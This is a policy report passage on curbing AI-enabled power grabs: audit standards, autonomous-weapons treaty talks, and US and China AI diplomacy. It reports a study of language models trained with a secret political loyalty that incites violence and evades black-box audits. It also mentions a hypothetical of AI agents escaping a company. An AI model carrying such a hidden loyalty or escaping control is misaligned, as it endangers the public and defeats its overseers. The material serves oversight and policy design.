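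Western governments also have interests to protect. *Corporations and the making of public standards in international law* describes how they united against the Chinese proposals on human rights grounds when corporate influence was also at stake. The European Commission reportedly left ETSI, a third European standards organisation, out of its work on the AI Act because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

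### Access to the strongest internal models

A standard against concentration of power would need requirements that an auditor can test. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards is a useful guide because it calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. "Prevent abuse of power" would meet neither criterion. A rule would meet both if it listed who may use a company's strongest internal model and who must approve each addition to the list.

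An auditor can check a rule that restricts access to an AI model today. The auditor can compare the accounts listed in the company's access system with the approvals, and try to log in with an account that should not work. The auditor can also look for exemptions from safety filters.

It is much harder to establish that the company has no other models, because the company tells the auditor what to inspect. Comparing the company's total computing power with the work it has declared might expose a large secret training run, but would probably miss a modified copy of a known model, which takes far less computing power to make.

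### Logs of internal use

The standard should also require a log of what people ask the strongest models to do. Some of the technical details could come from the work European standards bodies are already doing on record-keeping for high-risk AI. An auditor can submit test requests, see whether they appear in the log, and check whether anyone inside the company can delete entries. Storing a copy with an outside body would make deletion harder.

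Test requests show that the ordinary route to the model is logged, but not that every route is. An engineer with direct access to the machines might run an unlogged copy of the model. Regularly comparing the log with the machines' workload would make this more likely to be caught, though small jobs could still go unnoticed.

Even a complete log does not show a person's purpose. If a chief executive asks for a profile of every member of a committee that regulates the company, the request could be ordinary preparation for a hearing or the first step towards blackmail. An overseer could use the log to ask questions and follow what happened next, provided the overseer does not work for the chief executive.

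### Tests for secret loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows why auditors need to see the training data as well as the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to serve one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician would benefit.

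The researchers then tried to find the loyalty by talking to the models. They asked about it directly, wrote the opening of a reply for the model to continue, and used an automated auditing tool called Petri. They varied how much the auditor knew:

- When the auditor did not know which politician the model served, none of the five manual techniques found the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what triggered it. Petri could not reliably tell the tampered models from the originals.
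- When the auditor knew the politician but not the trigger, the best result for any manual technique was 17% of attempts.
- When the auditor knew both, Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits. But some untampered models also gave answers that looked loyal, so even this was not clear proof.

A real auditor might reasonably start by checking whether a model serves the chief executive or the president. That would help, but the model could also serve an adviser or a foreign government that the auditor had not considered.

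Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated random samples of 100 conversations by how concerning they were and identified tampered examples even when these made up about 3% of the data. Its warnings became less accurate as that share fell.

A careful plotter could dilute the tampering further. If 10,000 out of ten million conversations had been tampered with, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one of them. A sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance, and an AI monitor could read that many quickly. The monitor would still have to recognise the tampering, which might be subtler than an incitement to violence.

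The auditor also needs to know that the data are genuine, since an executive who ordered the tampering could hand over a clean copy. A company could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the data before training, so that the body could detect any later change. This would not prove that the company trained the model on those data and nothing else. Repeating part of the training could test that, but it would be expensive for a frontier model.

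These experiments used models much smaller than today's frontier systems and did not include methods that look inside a model's computations. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which such methods recovered hidden objectives that direct questions missed, so an audit with full access might do better. For now, an auditor could honestly certify which tests it ran and what access the company gave, but not that a model is free of secret loyalties.

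### Safeguards that one person can override

An auditor can test a two-person approval rule by having one administrator try to switch off a safeguard or change a model's training alone. The system should block either action until a second person approves it. The auditor should also check emergency accounts, which often bypass normal controls.

Companies that follow the EU Code of Practice must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). An auditor can check whether different people hold these roles and have the staff, information and computing power they need.

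No technical test can establish whether the second approver would dare to refuse. If the chief executive can dismiss both approvers, the second approval may not be an independent check. Letting an AI agent give the second approval would be worse if the agent ran on a model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive. A stronger standard would require someone outside the chief executive's control to appoint one of the approvers, and would require any dismissal of an approver to be reported to the board and a regulator.

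Together, these checks would be most effective against a company leader who tries to use AI to gain political power. They could restrain a head of government only if they also applied to the government's own systems, but the AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. They would not stop one state from dominating others, because a country could pass every check and still use its lead in AI to impose its terms on them.

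### The network of evaluation institutes

Government institutes that test AI could develop some of the missing methods. According to the UK AI Security Institute (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 to focus on the science of measurement, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

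The Paris Declaration recognises that the network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. This is useful because the United States belongs to the network but did not sign the declaration, so American officials can work on shared tests without accepting the declaration's other promises. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

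In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide to best practice. Common methods help institutes compare models' skills, such as writing code or finding software flaws. They help less with detecting a hidden loyalty, as Petri's failure suggests, unless the institutes can also see how a company trained its model. The network could improve these methods by having one institute secretly tamper with models and asking the others to find out how. A method that worked could then become part of an ISO standard.

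The institutes share methods but do not act as an international inspectorate, and China is not a member of their network. Because they answer to governments, they are better placed to examine a company than to examine the leader who controls their budget.

### Checks between rival states

Verification is hardest for the commitments whose breach would matter most, such as a promise that no single person can command a country's military AI. That promise concerns software and permissions, which officials could change minutes after inspectors leave. Limits on nuclear missiles are easier to verify because missiles are large, few in number and slow to build. Under the New START treaty, in which Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and satellites could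 watch the launch sites between visits.

Inspection would also reveal too much to rivals. Anyone looking for a secret loyalty in a military model needs access to the model and its training data, and that access would let a rival copy the model or find ways to attack it. If a state showed that several officers must approve an order, the rival would learn whom to bribe or kill.

Nuclear scientists needed a way to check warheads without revealing their secret designs. They developed devices that measure a warhead behind a screen and reveal only whether it matches an agreed description. A similar system for AI might run agreed tests on a model inside a sealed computer and release only the results. Both governments would have to trust the computer and confirm that the model inside was the one in use. The tests would also have to be much better than those available now, because a tampered model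 could pass current tests.

Large data centres are hard to hide, so rivals can use satellite images and electricity consumption to find them and roughly estimate a country's computing power. These estimates help them judge whether one state is gaining a lead over others, but are almost useless for judging whether a president has escaped the control of parliament.

A country's own legislature, courts and independent auditors are better placed than foreign inspectors to check secret AI systems, because they can examine them without revealing them to a rival. An international standard could still list what they should look for. China and the United States both take part in ISO's work on AI, so they could agree on such a standard even if neither would let the other check its compliance.

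## The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. On 21 November 2026, its members agreed to spend two more years working on rules for autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, mainly because Russia and the United States objected.

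Even a treaty might have done little to prevent concentration of power. The talks concern armed conflict, so they largely leave out a government's use of autonomous weapons against protesters or its own parliament. These uses matter most for a seizure of power within a state, because autonomous weapons may carry out unlawful orders that soldiers and police could refuse.

### Soldiers who refuse orders

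Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but many legal systems limit that duty. German law forbids soldiers to carry out an order if doing so would be a crime. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier cannot use orders as a defence if they were manifestly unlawful, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always are. Troops who obey an order to fire on a peaceful crowd therefore risk prison.

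The law gives less guidance when an order is ambiguous. Soldiers sent to surround a parliament may not know whether they are protecting it or shutting it down, and a presumption that orders are lawful then favours whoever gave the order.

Reluctant soldiers can matter even if they never openly refuse orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out, but the commander did not do so. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

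A single refusal may achieve nothing. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders to which trained professionals would be more likely to object. Engineers could build machines that refuse such orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would. But one software update could change every machine at once, so a usurper would need to control that update rather than persuade thousands of soldiers who each decide for themselves.

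Rulers who distrust their officers have a particular reason to automate their militaries. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes Georgetown University research on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. The researchers suggest that China's leaders are pursuing military AI partly to make up for their growing distrust of senior commanders, more than half of whom they have purged since 2022. The researchers are inferring motive, but their explanation fits the older pattern of autocrats who fear their own generals.

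### The two tiers of the draft rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group worked by consensus, so any member could block any sentence in the draft.

Support grew for a structure with two tiers, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, explain. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The second would regulate the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from December 2025, shows what this could mean:

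| Tier | What the draft contained |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | No weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires |
| Regulation | A responsible chain of command, limits on the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and no major changes to its mission without human intervention |

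Some of these conditions could slow a coup. A weapon that can make only a few attacks in a small area before a person must intervene keeps more people involved than one that patrols a capital for a month.

The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but doesn't specify whose. A president who commands ten thousand drones through a loyal general has a chain of command and plenty of control. The requirement therefore protects civilians from machines that nobody directs, but offers little protection when one person has firm control of them. A coup plotter might not need autonomous weapons, since a drone falls outside the draft's definition if an operator approves each target, and a few hundred loyal operators could direct a large fleet. A rule against seizures of power would also have to limit how much force one person can command.

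### What the United States and Russia removed

The draft became weaker during the group's last week, which ended on 4 September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, deleted a paragraph on the manufacture of unlawful weapons early on. He explained that some governments would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties they already had.

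American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours behind closed doors revising the text on the final day, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision for humans to review targets that AI had identified. The *Post* had earlier reported that an Anthropic chatbot helped the American military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

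Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that monitors abuses by governments, found that the final report also dropped references to design and development, and to making a machine's decisions explainable and traceable. The group noted that the report narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to humanitarian law. That last change matters most for power within a state, because human rights law, which governs how police treat citizens, is part of international law but not of humanitarian law.

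Traceability would also have mattered, because a president can blame a malfunction if nobody can reconstruct why a drone fired on a crowd. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to either, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a weapon had a secret loyalty.

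The report did keep a requirement for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the report as a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in November for a review conference, which had to decide what to do with the report. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

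*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the talks. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

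The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This is partly right, because the group now has to write an instrument rather than a list of elements. But Russia or the United States can still block the instrument at the end, after armies have had two more years to buy these weapons.

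### The states that object, and their reasons

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected the weapons to reduce the harm of war, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate accepted that humans must keep control but wanted each state to decide how. Within a state, this would let the government that most needs a check on its power choose how the weapons are controlled.

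The American government prefers voluntary norms. According to Bruun and colleagues, it regards human judgement and control as useful guidance for complying with the law, not as an existing legal requirement. In September its delegate asked for more years and meetings to work through the legal and technical details. A 2023 Pentagon rule requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026.

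Other military powers are less openly opposed. India wants the expert group to continue its discussions and warned in September against stigmatising new technologies. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It has sometimes supported some kind of ban, while its army is automating quickly.

Most governments want to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. The count includes states that are only open to such an instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. They argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind.

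Votes in the UN General Assembly show the same imbalance. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. Russia voted against all three, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the third. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions mostly call for more discussion, so a vote for one does not show that a government would accept a ban.

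### Declarations on responsible military AI

Governments have also signed voluntary declarations on military AI, but support from the strongest armies has fallen. China endorsed the declaration from the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the one from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. The United States joined more than 60 countries in endorsing the Seoul declaration. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and both the United States and China declined, as Hiebert reports. The third declaration drew on recommendations that humans remain responsible for military AI throughout its life and that AI never be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

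A separate American declaration from 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it does not cover a drone that fires on a crowd because the president ordered it to, since that behaviour is intended.

### Protesters outside a parliament

Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave office. A crowd gathers outside parliament, the police hesitate to disperse it, and the president sends armed drones to do so.

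A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would probably not apply if a president used autonomous weapons against unrest at home. The convention covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but it excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". It also preserves a government's responsibility to maintain law and order by legitimate means, and the president would describe the operation in those terms.

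Human rights law does apply, and UN principles allow police to use firearms to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Killing peaceful protesters is therefore already illegal, but courts can punish the president for ordering it only if the president loses power. No rule applies earlier to stop the government from acquiring a force that would carry out such an order without objecting.

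The president might also call the protesters insurgents. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, which police may not do. Whether a protest is legally an insurgency depends on how organised and intense the fighting is, not on what the president calls it. However, someone has to set which law a machine follows, and in this case that person works for the president.

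Governments have discussed this gap only outside the talks that might produce a treaty. In May 2025, representatives of 96 states attended informal consultations at the General Assembly in New York. Many governments and observers welcomed the chance to consider human rights outside armed conflict, including in law enforcement. Most still preferred to keep the main talks in Geneva.

### Proposals for use at home

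In a paper for the September talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC 2026). The recommendation is meant for war, but the prohibition would also cover most of the autonomous weapons that threaten a crowd and leave out those that do not. For example, a small drone that hunts people is well suited to attacking protesters, while a system that shoots down missiles is nearly useless against them. The prohibition would help less if part of the army resisted a coup, because the plotters could use drones that attack vehicles to destroy the loyal units' transport.

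A ban on making or owning such weapons would protect citizens better than a ban on using them in war, because a usurper would have none to turn against them. The paragraph on manufacture that the chair deleted in September would not have achieved this, because its December version covered only weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. A drone that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would have been legal to build, and nothing in the paragraph would have stopped a government from later aiming it at civilians.

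Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, ideally for the police as well as the military. American law already limits the army's role in law enforcement, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops against a rebellion, so a ban without such an exception would go further than current law. Amodei bases the ban on the weapons' purpose, since he sees no justification for using them against Americans. This is better than a ban based on location, which would stop Ukraine from using these weapons against an invasion on its own soil.

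He also wants the weapons, and any systems that direct them, to respond to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. A court or legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority.

An off switch has practical problems. An enemy could hack it or bomb the building that houses it. Judges may need days to decide a case, but a coup can succeed overnight. A president could also arrest the judges or replace them beforehand.

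One partial safeguard against a coup would be to make autonomous weapons stop working unless both a court and the legislature renewed their authorisation, perhaps every month. A usurper who arrested the judges would lose the use of the weapons when the authorisation expired, but the safeguard would do little against a plotter who needed them for only one night. The period would have to be longer in wartime, and auditors would need to check that nobody had built in a way around the limit.

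Training the weapons to recognise legitimate authority would be harder still, because the authorities may disagree in a crisis. A simpler rule would have the weapons return to base whenever the courts, the legislature and the head of government gave conflicting instructions. This rule could still be dangerous during an invasion, because a single captured or bribed official could disable the country's defences by giving a conflicting order.

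Companies that supply the military can also refuse some uses. Anthropic would not license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous weapons until it considered the models reliable enough. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and, on the same day, made a deal with OpenAI. An OpenAI official said the deal kept OpenAI's models out of weapons by limiting them to the cloud. The episode shows that one supplier's refusal is a weak limit when a competitor will take the contract, whereas a legal ban would bind all suppliers equally.

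None of these measures deals fully with a company that builds its own armed force. The December draft would have required states to suppress violations by people on their territory, but again mainly violations of the laws of war. National laws on private armies and weapons are a stronger barrier, as long as the government can still enforce them.

### The case for having such weapons

Democracies have good military reasons to want autonomous weapons. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself is still useful after it loses contact. Incoming missiles can also arrive too fast for a person to assess them. A small country facing a larger army may not have enough soldiers, and autonomous weapons let it defend a long border with fewer of its citizens dying. Amodei accepts the case for using fully autonomous weapons against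 foreign aggressors and gives a Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example.

A democracy that gave up autonomous weapons while its enemy kept them could lose a war and, with it, the ability to hold elections. A treaty that only democracies obeyed could therefore make it more likely that one state would dominate the others. Guterres nevertheless wants a complete ban. He said in Bridgetown that it was "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill, according to allAfrica.

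The military argument is convincing for defence against an invader, but it does not justify using the weapons on a country's own people, and the same drones can do both. A country that replaces most of its infantry with machines becomes safer from its neighbours but more vulnerable to its own leaders. It could reduce that risk by keeping human crews in units near the capital, and by dividing command and using several developers, as Forethought recommends.

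### A treaty outside the Geneva talks

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could negotiate through the General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the talks, with some reason, because a treaty without Russia and the United States would not restrain either of them in war.

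Their absence would matter much less for a rule on domestic use. A country that promises never to use autonomous weapons on its own protesters gives its enemies no advantage on the battlefield, so it has little reason to wait for its rivals. One model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans its members from using chemical weapons "under any circumstances", including at home, and requires them to make such use a crime in national law, though police may still use tear gas. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could prohibit their use against people outside armed conflict while allowing air defence and other systems that protect a country from attack. Some of the governments most likely to abuse these weapons would not join, but in the countries that did, soldiers, engineers and suppliers would know in advance that an order to deploy the weapons against a crowd was illegal.

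## American and Chinese plans for AI rules

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced AI, and each has a plan for spreading it abroad. The United States plans to stay ahead, sell its technology to friendly governments and reject rules made by global bodies. China supports rules made through the United Nations and equal access for every state, but it regards a government's use of AI at home as that government's own business.

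Neither plan would do much to restrain the leader of the country that wrote it. The two governments did agree in September 2026 to warn each other about AI accidents. In November, according to the American side, they also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Both agreements deal with AI that acts on its own, so a ruler could use obedient AI to seize power without breaking either.

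### The American programme

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of the plan promotes growth through lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, and more use of AI in government and the armed forces. In an opening statement, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

The plan's foreign policy is based on the premise that other countries will depend on someone's AI, and that it should be America's. The government would export chips, models, software and technical standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". American diplomats would oppose burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence in bodies such as the UN and the OECD.

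An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and models to applications for schools or farms, and the Commerce Department can help the groups it selects get government loans and guarantees. A ministry that buys a package gets a working system quickly, but its suppliers at every level are linked and subject to American export law, so switching to others would be expensive.

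Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has twice made the American case against global AI rules at the UN Security Council. In September 2025 he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). That same week, Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg 2026).

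A serious argument for this position is that a world body able to license or stop AI everywhere would itself concentrate a great deal of power, and authoritarian governments would have votes in it. But this argument applies only to a strong central body. A shared rule that two people must approve any change to a military model's training would not centralise power, and the American plan doesn't include such a rule.

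The programme contains one rule about loyalty inside government, set out in another order from July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which resembles Forethought's proposal that government AI should not serve a political party. However, officials who answer to the president judge whether a model is neutral, and they may make exceptions for national security systems.

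### The Chinese programme

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American one, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include help for poorer countries, support for open-source AI, common technical standards, and a system for testing and grading risks. China wants most of this to happen through the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

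The plan names respect for national sovereignty as a principle. Under the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, this means that companies should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs, and every state should have an equal right to develop AI whatever its political system. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups of countries, an objection that applies to American chip controls.

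Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and it aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

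Xi presented WAICO the next day as an answer to the Global South's call. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. In the same speech, he said that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

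WAICO could spread power or concentrate it, depending on who pays for it and how its members vote. If China supplies most of the money and computing power, poorer members could become dependent on it, so McNeil's worry about the UN's Global Fund for AI applies here too. The organisation's stated aims do not cover how member governments treat their own courts or opposition.

China's draft export controls complicate its offer of equal access. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's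 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse, which may well be true. A country that has already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep running it even if China restricts exports, but it may need the Chinese government's permission to install the next version, much as buyers of advanced American chips need permission from the US government.

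### Fairness, sovereignty and democratic values

Both governments use the same words for different things:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Balanced trade and open markets for American companies | Equal rights for all states to develop AI, with more say for poorer ones |
| Sovereignty | No global body above national governments | No outside interference in how a government uses AI at home |
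| Democratic values | Free speech, and models without an imposed ideology | Equality between states, whatever their political system |

American and Chinese leaders also both use the word "reciprocity". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi speaks of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that in the AI talks China takes reciprocity to mean that the United States can't define a serious incident alone.

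Neither programme does much about the danger of a leader seizing power within a state. The American export order requires packages to follow existing American export rules, but it sets no condition to stop a buyer from using AI against judges or the opposition. China's idea of sovereignty protects such a buyer from criticism. Within China, rules from 2023 protect the ruling party by requiring public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidding content that incites people to subvert the state. The rules don't protect anybody from a ruler who uses AI against them.

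A Chinese official could reply that tight state control makes it harder for a company boss or a general to take over. This is probably right, but someone at the top of the party would then meet the least resistance in seizing power.

On company dominance, the American plan encourages open-weight models partly so that start-ups do not have to depend on one supplier, but it also removes rules that might restrain the largest developers. China's government can discipline the country's companies, though this power does not constrain the officials who hold it. In 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public days before its shares were due to start trading.

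On paper, the two countries differ most clearly on dominance over other states. China opposes it in its texts, while the United States aims for a version of it in its plan. Governments such as Indonesia's or Kenya's should still ask what China would do if it took the lead, because the October draft suggests that China, like the United States, wants to decide who receives its best technology.

### The incident channel

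In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the United States and China came close to an armed confrontation because of an AI error. According to Huxiu, which draws on a CNN report, American military intelligence analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

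CNN published the story on 18 September. Two days later, Vice-Premier He Lifeng talked for eight hours with Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government has linked the agreement to the ship, so the dates are the only evidence of a connection.

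*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely. Both promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", another in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026).

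Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) finds that Trump's position contrasts even with Xi's.

The deal looks closer to what Washington wanted. On 28 September, a foreign journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether China had given up its broader ambitions in favour of a narrow warning system. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel for a "fair and reasonable" system of global governance (Sputnik, 2026, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, in Chinese).

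Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and start breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American servers during a dispute over Taiwan. If the US government calls within the hour, admits the accident and shares the network addresses the agents are using, China can block them and has less reason to retaliate. Chinese officials still have to decide whether to believe this account, since a government planning a real attack might say the same thing.

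That decision would be easier if the officials on both ends already knew each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. An incident in February 2023 supports their argument. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

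The governments also have to agree on what to report. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October article by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks: what counts as a major risk, how quickly a government must report it, and what happens if it doesn't. A week before the talks, Bessent said he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Abiri (2026) argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the talks should next cover duties before release, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong.

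### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

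The Chinese account is more general (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). It reports that Xi called for better communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. It also reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

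In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's description is accurate, the new understanding would extend that principle to every major military operation. This could prevent a war caused by one army's software misreading the other's exercise.

Like the draft rules on autonomous weapons, it offers almost no protection against a coup, because a president can satisfy it by giving the order personally. Neither government has publicly proposed requiring a second approval from someone outside the leader's control.

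Two days before the leaders met, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The published accounts of the meeting do not settle either point.

The two countries continued to compete throughout. Greer had kept chip export controls off the agenda in September, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

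### Why accidents are easier than limits

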